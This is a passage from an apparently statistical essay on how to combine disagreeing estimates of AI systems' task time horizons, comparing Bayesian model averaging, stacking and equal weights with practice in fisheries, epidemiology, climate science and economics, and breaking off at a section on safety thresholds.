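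p(M_k|D) = p(D|M_k) p(M_k) / Σ p(D|M_l) p(M_l).

The term p(D|M_k) is the probability of the data under candidate M_k, averaged over the prior distribution of its parameters. *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging* (Sroka, Lee and colleagues, 2006) defines p(M_k) as the analyst's prior probability that M_k is the true model. These prior probabilities add up to 1, so the formula assumes that one of the candidates is true.

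BMA has a respectable record on ordinary statistical problems. In one of the tutorial's examples, on survival in a liver disease, the most probable set of predictors had only 17% of the probability, so relying on it alone would have hidden a lot of uncertainty. Hoeting and colleagues built their predictions using data from half of the patients and tested them on the other half. Of the patients whom BMA put in the high-risk group, 81% died, compared with 75% for a standard method of choosing one set of predictors and 72% for the most probable set. A comment printed with the tutorial points out that these percentages have standard errors of 5 or 6 points and calls the result "hardly a rousing victory for BMA".

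Those test patients also came from the same trial as the rest. With the newest AI systems, BMA can fail in two opposite ways.

If A and B fit the past equally well, p(D|A) equals p(D|B), and the two terms cancel. The weights are then the ones the analyst started with. An analyst who started with 80% on A would report a median of 8.9 hours, and one who started with 80% on B would report 29 hours from the same data. Methods that agree about past progress but disagree about the current level are close to this case.

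The weights also depend on assumptions that make no visible difference to either estimate. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a parameter whose value is probably between −1 and 1 and whose prior has a scale of 10. Increasing the scale to 100 would leave the estimate practically unchanged but would divide the candidate's probability by about 10. If A's analyst widened a prior in this way, A's estimate would still be 8 hours, but the odds would go from 1:1 to 10:1 in favour of B, and the combined median would rise from 16 hours to 31.

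The opposite failure occurs when one method fits slightly better. Under the formula in *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* (2025), the weights depend on the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that each method gave to the results, so a small advantage accumulates with every result. Suppose A's advantage is 0.01 per attempt on the natural logarithmic scale, meaning that A typically gave the actual result a probability about 1% higher, such as 70.7% instead of 70%. Over 10,000 attempts, the advantage adds up to 100, so the odds in favour of A are e^100, a 44-digit number. At eight runs per task, the typical number in METR's March 2026 note, 228 tasks give 1,824 attempts per AI system, so six systems would be enough to reach 10,000 attempts.

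The evidence doesn't justify that much confidence. The calculation treats every attempt as new information, but repeated runs of the same task mostly give the same result, and tasks in the same family resemble each other. The table shows what happens if the same average advantage of 0.01 applies to fewer independent results.

| Independent results | Odds in favour of A | Weight on A | Combined median | 95% interval |
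|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, one per attempt | e^100 to 1 | practically 100% | 8 hours | 4.1 to 16 hours |
| 228, one per task | 9.8 to 1 | 91% | 8.4 hours | 4.1 to 40 hours |
| 79, one per task family | 2.2 to 1 | 69% | 9.9 hours | 4.3 to 52 hours |

Therefore, 32 hours remains a serious possibility under some ways of counting the data but not others. Nobody knows the right count exactly, though 10,000 is certainly too high.

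Even with a perfect count, the favoured method could still be wrong. Yao and colleagues describe data drawn from a normal distribution centred on 3.4, with eight candidates centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As data accumulate, BMA puts all its weight on 3, the closest candidate. Each observation favours 3 over 4 by 0.1 log units on average, so 100 observations typically give odds of about 22,000 to 1 for 3 over 4, even though both are wrong.

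Yao and colleagues call a problem M-closed if the true statistical model is among the candidates, and M-open if it isn't and nobody can write it down. AI evaluation is M-open. Nobody thinks that an AI system's chance of success follows a logistic curve exactly, or that one number fully describes its abilities.

### Stacking

Stacking drops the question of which candidate is true and looks for the mixture that predicts best. The analyst leaves out one result, fits every candidate to the rest, and records the probability that each candidate gave to the omitted result. After doing this for all n results, the analyst looks for the weights w_k that maximise

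(1/n) Σ_i log( Σ_k w_k p(y_i | y_−i, M_k) ),

where y_i is the omitted result and y_−i stands for all the others. No weight can be negative, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose A gave the actual result a probability of 0.9 on coding tasks and 0.5 on research tasks, while B gave it 0.5 on coding tasks and 0.88 on research tasks. With equal numbers of attempts on both, A's log score is higher by an average of 0.011 per attempt, so after 10,000 attempts BMA would give B almost no weight. Stacking gives 53% to A and 47% to B, because the mixture is never badly wrong on either kind of task. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual results is 0.70 for the mixture and 0.67 for A alone.

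Yao and colleagues tested several ways of combining candidates in simulations. In one, 15 variables affected the outcome, but each of the 15 candidates used only one of them. Stacking predicted new data best at almost every sample size from 5 to 200. In another, the candidates included the true equation, so BMA's central assumption held. With enough data, most of the methods found that equation, but BMA did not, because of the priors on the parameters.

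Stacking also handles near-duplicates better. As Yao and colleagues added copies of one candidate to their list, BMA gave that candidate more weight and predicted worse, while the stacked prediction stayed the same. Equal weights have the same weakness as BMA. Adding a second version of B to the list would raise an equally weighted median from 16 hours to 25 without adding any new information.

Stacking weights can be unstable in small samples, and Yao and colleagues found their approximation poor with fewer than five observations per parameter. A mixture also can't produce an answer that its components all rule out. Yoo (2018, *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*) emphasises that a linear combination can't reproduce a truth that arose in some other way. If the true horizon is 16 hours, no weights on A and B will produce a distribution concentrated around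 that value.

Stacking is also difficult in practice because the candidate models must predict the same results. METR's statistical model predicts whether an AI system will pass METR's tasks, while Epoch AI's predicts benchmark scores. Someone would first have to convert ECI scores into probabilities of success on METR's tasks, and the weights would then partly depend on how accurate that conversion was.

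METR and outside statisticians have already used held-out tasks to compare different curves fitted to METR's own data. Anyone with the probabilities behind those comparisons could calculate stacking weights with little extra work. METR's March 2026 note shows eleven alternative curves for Opus 4.6 side by side without combining them, and Nguyen and Fithian use their scores to pick the best statistical model.

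### Equal weights and the forecast combination puzzle

Economists have combined forecasts since the 1960s and have often found that sophisticated weighting does no better than a plain average. They call this the forecast combination puzzle.

If A and B have independent errors, or errors with a known covariance, there is a formula for the best weight. Frazier and colleagues give it for unbiased forecasts:

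w_A = (σ_B² − σ_AB) / (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2σ_AB).

σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the errors, and σ_AB is their covariance. In the example of 8 and 32 hours, the variances are equal, so the best weights are equal whatever the covariance.

Suppose A's errors have an SD of 1 doubling, B's have an SD of 1.2, and the two are independent. The best weight on A is then 59%, which gives a combined variance of 0.59. Equal weights give 0.61, only 3% worse. But an analyst would have to estimate the best weight from past errors. That estimate would do better on average than 50% only if its standard error were below about 9 percentage points, which takes roughly 30 past AI systems whose true horizons are known. Nguyen and Fithian's data set has 26 AI systems, and nobody knows the true horizon of any of them.

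The economists Smith and Wallis gave essentially this explanation in 2009. As *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarises it, when the best weights are close to equal, the extra uncertainty from estimating them can outweigh the benefit of using them. Simple averages are still hard to beat with recent machine-learning methods. In *The Simulacrum* (2026), a neural network that learned to combine two families of forecasting methods beat their simple average in about 49 to 59% of cases, depending on the data set.

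The puzzle is weaker evidence for equal weights than it looks, because the usual tests can easily miss a real difference. Frazier and colleagues simulated data for which the best weights were 25% and 75%, then tested whether estimated weights predicted better than equal ones. With fewer than 1,000 observations, the test detected the improvement less than half the time. They also show that the puzzle disappears if the forecasting methods and the weights are estimated in one step. That requires all the underlying data, and METR keeps many of its tasks private.

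Equal weights do badly when one method is much worse than another. If B's errors had an SD of 2 doublings and A's had an SD of 1, their equally weighted average would have a variance of 1.25, compared with 1 for A alone. Equal weights are a sensible default among methods of similar quality, but someone has to judge which methods are similar enough.

Another argument for equal weights fits AI evaluation well. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) cites work by Hendry and Clements showing that weights tuned to the past may do worse than a simple average when every candidate model is wrong and conditions change suddenly. A new way of training AI systems could be that kind of change.

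### What past results can show about the newest systems

Scores on past AI systems can reveal a bad method. A curve should get a low weight if it predicts held-out tasks poorly or if its predictions are much too confident. If two curves predict equally well across the whole suite, the choice between them makes little difference for AI systems in the middle of the range.

The scores are much less informative about the top of the range. Much of the improvement that Nguyen and Fithian found came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so weights based on their scores would largely reflect how well each statistical model handles short horizons. Calculating the weights from only long tasks and recent AI systems would leave very few results, which is when stacking is least reliable.

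Held-out tasks also can't test a correction for noisy human times. Their recorded times contain the same kind of noise that flattens the uncorrected curve, so that curve can predict the held-out results better even when the corrected curve gives a truer horizon. Of the eight estimates of Opus 4.6's horizon, the four uncorrected ones have a geometric mean of 10.6 hours and the four corrected ones 7.3 hours. Stacking could help choose weights for the four curves, but the weight on the correction depends on how much one trusts the noise estimates.

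One good measurement in the range where methods disagree can do more to distinguish between them than thousands where they agree. Suppose METR built enough long tasks to measure the newest AI system again, with an independent error of half a doubling, and got 8 hours. That result would favour A over B by about 55 to 1. A result of 16 hours would leave the odds even and suggest that neither method was right.

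### Agreement between related methods

Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel. If K estimates each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

The part (1 − ρ)/K shrinks as methods are added, but ρ stays however long the list becomes.

| Correlation between errors | Two methods | Ten methods | Unlimited methods |
|---|---|---|---|
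| 0 | 50% of σ² | 10% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 82% | 80% |

If the methods' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten methods cuts the variance by only 18%, and averaging a thousand would cut it by just under 20%. Suppose ten methods all gave 8 hours with an SD of half a doubling. If their errors were independent, the 95% interval for the average would be 6.5 to 9.9 hours. With a correlation of 0.8, it would be 4.3 to 14.8 hours, hardly narrower than the interval for A alone.

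Methods that use the same tasks have correlated errors, because an unlucky choice of tasks affects all of them. Different curves fitted to METR's data also use the same runs. For Opus 4.6, the earlier calculation gave a sampling variance of 0.90 and a variance between the eight estimates of 0.09. If the eight share all of the sampling error, their correlation is about 0.91, and averaging them cuts the variance by only 8%.

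The ECI uses mostly different tests, so its evidence is more independent. But a horizon calculated from an ECI score is less so, because the conversion formula was fitted to METR's horizons. If METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be, horizons converted from the ECI will also be twice as long, and the two figures will agree even though both are wrong. The ECI can support METR's ranking of AI systems, or its estimate of how much one improved on another, but it can't show whether METR's horizons are the right length in hours.

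The same caution applies to forecasts of future AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find that expert surveys, prediction markets and projections from computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They argue that consistency across independent methods "strengthens the signal", but add that all the methods share significant limitations. This argument holds to the extent that the methods are independent. If the experts and traders had all looked at METR's chart, their forecasts would partly repeat the same evidence.

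An analyst could include the correlations in the weights. Suppose B's errors were twice as large as A's and had a correlation of 0.8 with them. The formula for the best weight would then give 133% to A and −33% to B. If A's estimate were 8 hours and B's were 32, the combined estimate would be 5 hours, lower than both. This is because an error that pushes both estimates up pushes B up further, so an unusually high B suggests that A is too high as well. But the result depends heavily on the correlation, which nobody can estimate well from a few AI systems. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, reports that in large comparisons, weights that ignored correlations did better than weights that tried to use them. A simpler safeguard is to average the methods that share a set of tasks first and then treat each set as one estimate.

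### A hindcast with re-measured systems

A hindcast is a fairer test of a combination than its fit to the data behind it. Forecasters withhold recent data, predict them, and compare the predictions with what happened. AI evaluation lacks a true value to compare with, but a later measurement on a larger suite is a reasonable substitute. A hindcast could work like this:

1. Choose a date, such as the month of an AI system's release, and discard every result published after it.
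2. Have each method produce a full probability distribution for the horizon that the larger suite will give.
3. Combine the distributions with equal weights, with stacking and with any other scheme under test, using only earlier AI systems to set the weights.
4. Score each method and each combination by the probability density it gave to the later measurement, and count how often the 95% intervals contained it.

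METR's move to a larger suite in January 2026 provides two well-known cases:

| AI system | Horizon on the older suite | Horizon on the larger suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 214 minutes | +0.64 doublings |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +0.15 doublings |

Both horizons rose, but two cases can't establish that the older suite was biased downwards for strong AI systems. The average change is 0.40 doublings, with a 95% confidence interval of −2.8 to +3.5 doublings, assuming that changes are normally distributed.

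The scores would be just as inconclusive. If one forecaster had predicted no change and another had predicted a rise of 0.4 doublings, both with an SD of half a doubling, the two results would favour the rise by only 1.9 to 1, even though 0.4 was chosen with hindsight. Thousands of attempts can make BMA far too certain, even when the two cases that test what people want to know provide little evidence either way.

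The later measurement is also an estimate. The larger suite kept many of the older tasks and their human times, so errors in those tasks carry over and a hindcast would miss them. The measurement can also be revised again. METR's later figure for Opus 4.5 is 4.9 hours, or about 294 minutes, which is nearly back to the original 289.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 had horizons of two to five hours, a range in which METR already had plenty of tasks. The longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update allow a harder test if METR uses them to remeasure Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders published predictions of 40 and 87 hours for Mythos Preview before METR had released any figure, so they could not have adjusted their methods to match it.

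### When averaging is justified

Averaging is reasonable when the methods estimate the same quantity for the same AI system, when their errors are large enough to explain the gap between them, and when no method is known to be much worse than the others in the range that matters. A narrower interval is justified only if the methods also use substantially separate evidence.

| Estimates | Same quantity? | Gap within the errors? | Separate evidence? |
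|---|---|---|---|
| Eight horizons for Opus 4.6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol | No | Does not apply | No |
| GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses | No | Does not apply | Partly |
| METR's horizon and success on company tasks | No | Does not apply | Yes |
| METR's horizon for Mythos Preview and the one predicted from Anthropic's index | Nominally | Yes | Partly |
| A and B, at 8 and 32 hours | Yes, by assumption | No | Unknown |

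For Opus 4.6, an average is a fair central estimate, but the interval should stay about as wide as METR's. For A and B, it is better to report 8 and 32 hours separately and look for the missing error. Anyone who must give a single distribution should use the linear pool and report its interval of 4.5 to 57 hours, without singling out 16 hours.

Mythos Preview is the most promising real case for averaging. METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours corresponds to an SD of 0.69 doublings. The prediction from Anthropic's index was 40 hours, with a typical conversion error of about 1.2 doublings. If we treat METR's 16 hours as a central estimate, although METR gives it as a minimum, and assume the errors are independent, the best weights are 75% for METR's figure and 25% for the prediction. The combined estimate is then 20 hours, with an interval from 9 to 45. Averaging reduces the SD only from 0.69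 to 0.60 doublings under these assumptions, and the real gain would be smaller because the prediction came from a line fitted to METR's earlier horizons.

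## How other fields combine estimates of a current state

Fisheries scientists estimate the size of fish stocks every year, and a few years later they usually learn how large their errors were. Epidemiologists, climate scientists and economists also use methods that agree better about the past than about the latest date. All of them can check at least some of their estimates against later evidence, so their experience shows which ways of combining methods produce accurate estimates.

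### Why the last year's stock is the least certain

A stock assessment estimates the size of a fish population. Scientists sort the catch by age to follow each year-class (all the fish hatched in one year) as boats catch it over time.

Suppose boats have caught 600,000 fish from one year-class since 2015, and none have died naturally. The number alive in 2015 was 600,000 plus the number still alive today. If one assessment model estimates that 100,000 are still alive and another estimates 200,000, the second estimate is twice the first. But their estimates for 2015 are 700,000 and 800,000, which differ by only 14%. The 2015 estimates are close mainly because both include the same 600,000 caught fish, so their closeness is not evidence that either model is right about today.

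Each new year of catches lets scientists replace part of the guess with a count. They can then compare their original estimate for 2020 with the one they would make now. If these revisions keep going in the same direction, the assessment has a retrospective pattern.

The usual measure of this is Mohn's rho, named after a fisheries scientist. To calculate it, scientists remove the latest year of data, refit the same assessment model and note its estimate for the last year that remains. They repeat this with two years removed, then three, usually up to five. Rho is the average relative difference between these early estimates and the ones from the full data:

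ρ = (1/n) Σ (early estimate − full estimate) / full estimate.

Here is an invented stock, in thousands of tonnes:

| Year | Estimate from data up to that year | Estimate from data up to 2025 | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 130 | 100 | +30% |
| 2021 | 120 | 100 | +20% |
| 2022 | 115 | 92 | +25% |
| 2023 | 108 | 90 | +20% |
| 2024 | 99 | 90 | +10% |

The average is 21%, so ρ = 0.21. By a common rule of thumb for long-lived fish, values above 0.20 or below −0.15 are a warning. Some assessments also correct the newest estimate by dividing it by 1 + ρ, which would reduce the 2025 estimate from 92,000 tonnes to 76,000. This assumes that whatever caused the errors in earlier estimates still affects the newest one.

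Estimates can be poor even when rho is close to zero, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Jardim and colleagues (2021) give North Sea cod as an example in *Operationalizing ensemble models for scientific advice to fisheries management*. In 2015, the international body that advises on the stock adopted a new assessment model and new data, and raised its estimate of the 2014 spawning stock by 82%. In 2017, it cut its estimate for 2016 by 17%. Compared with the revised figures, the original estimate for 2014 was 45% too low and the one for 2016 was 21% too high. The average of the two errors is −12%, which would pass the rule of thumb.

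Mohn's rho strictly applies to runs of a single assessment model, and here the advisers had changed models. But the revisions still mattered to the people who relied on the figures. The EU paused its cod management plan because the stock looked healthier, and a few years later the stock was approaching historic lows.

### The Pacific halibut ensemble

The International Pacific Halibut Commission (IPHC), which manages the fish for Canada and the United States, has combined several assessment models since 2012. Stewart and Hicks (2018), in *Modelling updates*, say it made the change because earlier assessments had a recurring retrospective bias and an outside review had called for a clearer separation between the science and decisions about catches.

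Parma observes in *Bayesian Approaches to the Analysis of Uncertainty* that the stated variances are usually small compared with how much the estimate for a given year changes from one assessment to the next. These changes are largest when the assessment methods also change.

The 2012 ensemble had three versions that assumed different natural death rates for female halibut. This assumption can change the estimated level of the stock while leaving its trend almost intact. Suppose boats caught 600,000 fish from a year-class that has now died out. If another 600,000 died naturally, the year-class began with 1.2 million fish, but if only 300,000 did, it began with 900,000. The estimate for every year-class changes by a similar factor, so the whole curve moves up or down.

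The commission has used four assessment models since 2014. Two fit a long series of data and two fit a short one. Within each pair, one model treats the whole coast as a single unit and the other separates the data into four regions. Only the short-series coastwide model takes the natural death rate as given, while the other three estimate it (IPHC, 2024). The two long-series models also allow for environmental effects on the number of young fish.

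All four models have to fit the same long decline, which Stewart and Hicks (2025) date from the late 1990s to about 2012. Their estimates can differ more on the size of the stock and the number of young fish, which take years to show up clearly in the data. IPHC's December 2025 overview compares recent year-classes with earlier ones, and the latest one it singles out hatched in 2017 (IPHC, 2025).

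The commission gave the four versions equal weight from 2015. Every year, its scientists checked whether some should have more weight, based on how well each version fitted the survey of the stock, how well it predicted the survey, and its retrospective behaviour. As of 2018, they had found no good reason to change the weights. They combine the four probability distributions into one, so the result includes the uncertainty within each version and the differences between versions. The commissioners receive the result as a decision table that sets out the risks of different catch limits.

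Stewart and Hicks found that averaging four versions did little to reduce changes from year to year, because new data moved all four in the same direction. If each version's annual revision has an SD of 10% and the revisions have a correlation of 0.9, the average of four still has an SD of 9.6%. With a correlation of 0.2, it would be 6.3%. Averaging just two versions with uncorrelated revisions would give 7.1%, which is better than four with a correlation of 0.9. Stewart and Hicks suggest that anyone building an ensemble should check this correlation.

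The ensemble's later record is hard to judge. The stock estimates in the 2025 assessment were very similar to the previous year's, but assessments a year apart share nearly all their data. A better test would be to compare the risks in the decision tables with what happened. The commission's scientific reviewers have recommended this analysis, according to a paper on the assessment's development (IPHC, 2025).

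### Choosing the members of an ensemble

Equal weights shift much of the responsibility to whoever chooses the methods. Jardim and colleagues warn against including near-duplicates, which together get too much weight, and methods so different that the combined distribution has separate peaks. They also advise against including an implausible method in the hope that the weights will correct for it.

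They suggest choosing the members and how to combine them during a full review, then keeping both for several years. This prevents anyone from choosing the members after seeing which ones give a convenient answer. They also suggest grouping members with similar results and dividing the weight between the groups before dividing it within them.

Neubauer, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in WCPFC stock assessments*, reviewed practice at the commission that manages tuna in the western and central Pacific. They found that keeping or rejecting a model in an ensemble, or changing its weight, can markedly change the estimated risk of a management option. The commission had no explicit rules for selecting or weighting models.

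### The UK's reproduction number

The effective reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several academic groups estimated R for the UK government, using different combinations of case, death and survey data.

Maishman, Schaap and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical methods used to combine the effective reproduction number, R(t)*, explain how to combine several groups' estimates of R(t). Each group supplied percentiles of its distribution for the same regions and the same date. The team converted each set of percentiles into a mean and a standard error, adjusting for very lopsided distributions. It then combined the means in a random-effects meta-analysis, a technique from medicine that allows the true value to differ somewhat between studies.

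Such an analysis normally gives more weight to estimates with smaller standard errors. Maishman and colleagues gave every group the same weight because a narrow interval might only mean that a group had left out some of the uncertainty. Their worked example, a region with estimates from 11 groups, supports this choice. These are five of the 11:

| Group | Median R | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.44 to 1.14 |
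| 5 | 0.795 | 0.790 to 0.800 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.75 to 1.16 |
| 10 | 0.830 | 0.818 to 0.843 |
| 11 | 0.93 | 0.84 to 1.03 |

Groups 5 and 10 gave by far the narrowest intervals, and the two don't overlap. If both groups were estimating the same R, at least one interval was probably too narrow. Yet weighting by the standard errors alone would give 87% of the weight to group 5 and 11% to group 10. The usual random-effects weights also allow for differences between the groups, so they are less extreme, but these two groups still dominated the result.

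Equal weights gave an R of 0.80 and the usual weights gave 0.81, so the choice of weights affected the interval's width much more than its centre. With equal weights, the standard errors in the example give a 90% interval of about 0.75 to 0.85. This combined interval rules out growth, which groups 4, 9 and 11 could not rule out on their own.

This is partly because averaging assumes that the groups' errors are independent and cancel, but some groups used similar data. When Maishman and colleagues allowed for shared types of data, no result changed by more than 0.01. Under the much harsher assumption that the groups' errors had a correlation of 1, the interval would be about 0.67 to 0.93. The conclusion that the epidemic was shrinking in that region would still hold, unless all the groups were also biased in the same direction.

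From May 2020, the government published R as a range, such as 0.7 to 0.9, with no central figure. A range made sense because the groups disagreed for legitimate reasons and nobody could say which was right. A single figure would also have encouraged people to read meaning into a change from 0.80 to 0.82. Maishman and colleagues also calculated a reliability score for each region, based on the number of cases and how unevenly they were spread. An average R may describe very little when cases are few or concentrated in one outbreak.

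Nobody could check R exactly, since that would require knowing about every infection. The best available checks were surveys, including a national one by the Office for National Statistics and a series of home-testing studies across England. These surveys also reach people who would never have sought a test. But they have their own sampling biases, so Maishman and colleagues treat them as informal checks on whether the combined estimates are feasible.

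### Climate models that warm too fast

Climate scientists combine simulations from research groups around the world, and for years they often weighted every climate model equally. This became hard to defend with CMIP6, the newest collection of simulations when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its 2021 report. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C in CMIP6, but the IPCC judged from several kinds of evidence that it was likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C.

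A climate model can match past warming and still be too sensitive to greenhouse gases. These gases warm the planet, and aerosols, tiny particles from sources such as burning coal, mostly cool it. Suppose one model has 1.2°C of greenhouse warming and 0.2°C of aerosol cooling, and another has 1.8°C and 0.8°C. Both show 1°C of past warming. If greenhouse warming then grows by half and aerosol cooling stays the same, the first shows 1.6°C and the second 1.9°C.

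Recent decades are therefore a better test of a climate model than the whole twentieth century. Global aerosol cooling has changed less since about 1980, so a model that is too sensitive tends to warm too fast over this period. In 2021, the IPCC used observed warming, among other evidence, to narrow its projections of global temperature. Its previous report had relied mainly on the spread of the simulations.

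One popular scheme also gives less weight to climate models that resemble each other, which they often do because research groups share computer code. The weight of climate model i is proportional to

exp(−D_i²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(−S_ij²/σ_S²)).

D_i is the distance between simulation i and the observations, and S_ij is the distance between simulations i and j. The constants σ_D and σ_S set the scales against which these distances are measured. If D_i equals σ_D, the numerator is 0.37, and at twice that distance it is 0.02. Two identical climate models have S = 0, so the denominator is 2 for each of them, and together they count as one model.

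Brunner and colleagues (2020) applied this scheme to 33 climate models from CMIP6. In a scenario with very high emissions, it lowered the average projected warming by the end of the century from 4.1 to 3.7°C. Nobody can check that result for decades, so they tested the scheme by treating each model in turn as the real world, weighting the others by how well they matched its past, and comparing the weighted forecast with its future. Weighting improved the forecasts on average, though not in every case.

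The IPCC used a simpler safeguard in its 2013 report. It took the range that contained 90% of the simulations but called it only "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66%. It did this because it judged that the climate models could share errors that the spread between them didn't show.

### The output gap

The output gap is the difference between what an economy produces and its potential output, which is what it could produce without pushing up inflation. Central banks want to know the current gap, but nobody can observe potential output, so economists estimate it by fitting a trend.

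Suppose output has been growing by 2 points a quarter and then jumps to 2 points above the trend. If it falls back, the economy was overheating and the output gap was about +2. If the faster growth continues, potential output had risen too and the gap was close to zero. Economists can't tell which happened until they have data from later quarters.

Orphanides and van Norden (2002), in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, measured how much this matters for the United States. They applied several common methods separately and, for each one, compared three estimates of the output gap for the same quarter. The first used only the figures published at the time, the second used the corrected figures up to that quarter, and the third used all the data, including later quarters.

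The revisions were about as large as the gaps themselves. Most of the revision came from adding data for later quarters rather than from correcting the published figures, so an economist with perfect data up to the present would still have made most of the errors.

Averaging these methods might have given steadier estimates, but it could not have supplied the missing quarters of data. The final estimates also differ between methods because each defines the trend differently. Comparing a method's early estimate with its later one shows the size of the revision, but neither is a direct observation of the gap.

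### What could check an estimate of AI capability

AI evaluation has one advantage over all these fields, which is that a released system can be tested again later because it stays the same for as long as its developer keeps a copy. METR could run Claude Opus 4.6 on a better suite of tasks built in 2028 if Anthropic still made the model available. Fisheries scientists cannot go back and count the halibut of 2012, so they have to infer the size of that stock from later catches.

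The other fields' checks have equivalents too:

| Check in another field | Equivalent for an AI system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Later catches from the same year-class | Retesting the same AI system on longer tasks | Reused tasks keep their old errors |
| Surveys of randomly chosen people | Testing on randomly chosen real work | Applies only to the workplace in the sample |
| Recent observed warming | Results on tasks kept out of the fit | Few tasks are long enough |
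| Later quarters of output | Results of later AI systems | Reveal the trend, not an earlier system's level |

If Claude Mythos Preview's successors continue on a steeper line, it was probably the start of an acceleration. If they don't, it may have been a single jump. Its own time horizon could still be 16 hours or 40 hours in either case, so later AI systems don't provide a check on the current level.

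The random sample would fill the largest gap in the current evidence. OpenAI's success rates cover only the tasks its researchers chose to delegate, much as COVID-19 case counts covered only the people who came forward for a test. A company could draw tasks at random from its staff's work before anyone decides whether to delegate them. Agents would attempt all of the tasks, and staff would also do some of them so that the company could measure how long they take people.

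Such a sample need not be huge. With 200 independent tasks of about the length that agents complete half the time, the pass rate would have a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Using the slope of 0.66 calculated earlier from OpenAI's October data, this corresponds to about 0.3 doublings of the horizon, a third of the sampling error in METR's figure for Opus 4.6. The sample would describe work at that company only, and someone would still have to judge whether each result was good enough to use.

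### Checks that need no new measurements

METR could borrow the retrospective method now. GPT-5 has a horizon of 214 minutes, well within the range of task lengths in the current suite. METR could remove every task longer than about four hours, refit the curve and see what horizon GPT-5 would get. It could do the same for other AI systems with horizons of one to five hours, each time cutting the suite off just above that system's horizon. If the shortened suites consistently gave horizons that were too long, the horizons of AI systems at the top of the full suite would probably be too long as well.

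Epoch AI could remove scores by date instead. It would refit the ECI using only the results available in, say, August 2025, and compare the score this gives the newest AI system at that time with the same system's score today. The same check would not work for METR's horizons, because METR fits each AI system separately.

Mohn's rho needs adapting. The ECI's zero point is arbitrary, so its revisions should be in points, not percentages. Horizons have a true zero, so percentage revisions are meaningful for them. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two of the AI systems that METR remeasured in January 2026, rho is −0.23. That is outside the range given by the rule of thumb for fish, but a proper check would cover every remeasured AI system, and METR had also changed the suite. The average change in doublings is a better measure for horizons, because it treats estimates of half and twice the later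 value as equally wrong.

The revisions are also worth keeping for the test Stewart and Hicks recommend. If METR and Epoch AI archived every figure with its date, anyone could check whether their estimates tend to move together when new results arrive.

When the true value is unknown, researchers can also test their methods on simulated data, for which it is known. Jardim and colleagues describe "super-ensembles", in which scientists simulate fish stocks of known size, run several assessment methods on the simulated data, and learn how the methods' estimates relate to the true sizes. They then use that relationship to combine the same methods' estimates for real stocks. An evaluator could likewise simulate an AI system with a 16-hour horizon, generate passes and failures for tasks with the same lengths as METR's, and fit each candidate curve to the results. Repeating this with simulated systems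 that follow different curves would show how wrong each method is when its assumptions fail.

Simulations can test the fitting procedure near the top of the suite, where real results are scarce. They can't show whether METR's tasks resemble real work or whether its human times are right, since the evaluator has to assume both.

### What carries over and what doesn't

Equal weights carry over fairly well to AI capability evaluations. Both the halibut scientists and the UK team chose them without knowing the true answer, after somebody had checked that each method was credible. The case for equal weights is weaker for AI systems because there are few methods and most of the published horizons rely on one organisation's tasks. Giving each set of tasks one vote, as the previous section suggested, is closer to how the climate scheme treats near-copies.

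The climate scheme's way of finding copies should be used with care in AI evaluation. It compares detailed maps of temperature and other quantities, and two separately built climate models are unlikely to match on all of them by chance. A capability method may give only one number per AI system. Two independent methods that are both accurate would give similar numbers, and the scheme would reduce their weights because they agree. It is safer to judge independence by what the methods share, such as tasks, human times and harnesses.

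Weighting by performance works less well for capability evaluations. Climate scientists can compare the simulations with observed warming over the recent decades when they diverge, but evaluators have few results from the range where their methods disagree.

It also matters whether the quantity has a true value that later evidence can approach. Maishman and colleagues describe R as a physical quantity that one could measure with perfect knowledge of every infection. A time horizon is similar once the tasks, harness and scoring rules are specified. The ECI is more like the output gap, because later results can show that a score was unstable but not that the final score is true.

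The IPCC claims less confidence than the spread of estimates suggests, a practice that doesn't depend on any later check. Calling METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 a "likely" range would similarly allow for errors that its bootstrap leaves out. How much to lower the confidence is a judgement, as it was for the IPCC.

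## When a safety threshold lies between the estimates

A difference between capability estimates affects a decision only when a threshold for action lies between them. AI companies set such thresholds in their safety policies and promise stronger safeguards once their AI systems cross them.

Suppose method A gives a 20% chance that an AI system has crossed the line and method B gives 70%. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, in which the company pays for safeguards it didn't need. Let M be the cost of a missed crossing, in which it goes without safeguards it did need. If p is the chance of a crossing, acting costs (1 − p)F on average and not acting costs pM. Acting is therefore cheaper when

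p > F / (F + M).

If a missed crossing is five times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act when the probability of a crossing is above 1/6, or about 17%. The probabilities from A and B are both higher than that, so the company should act under either. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the company should act above 50%, and A and B lead to different decisions. This happens only when a missed crossing is between 0.43 and 4 times as bad as a false alarm, so it is worth discussing how bad each mistake would be before arguing about the methods.

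### Four rules for acting under disagreement

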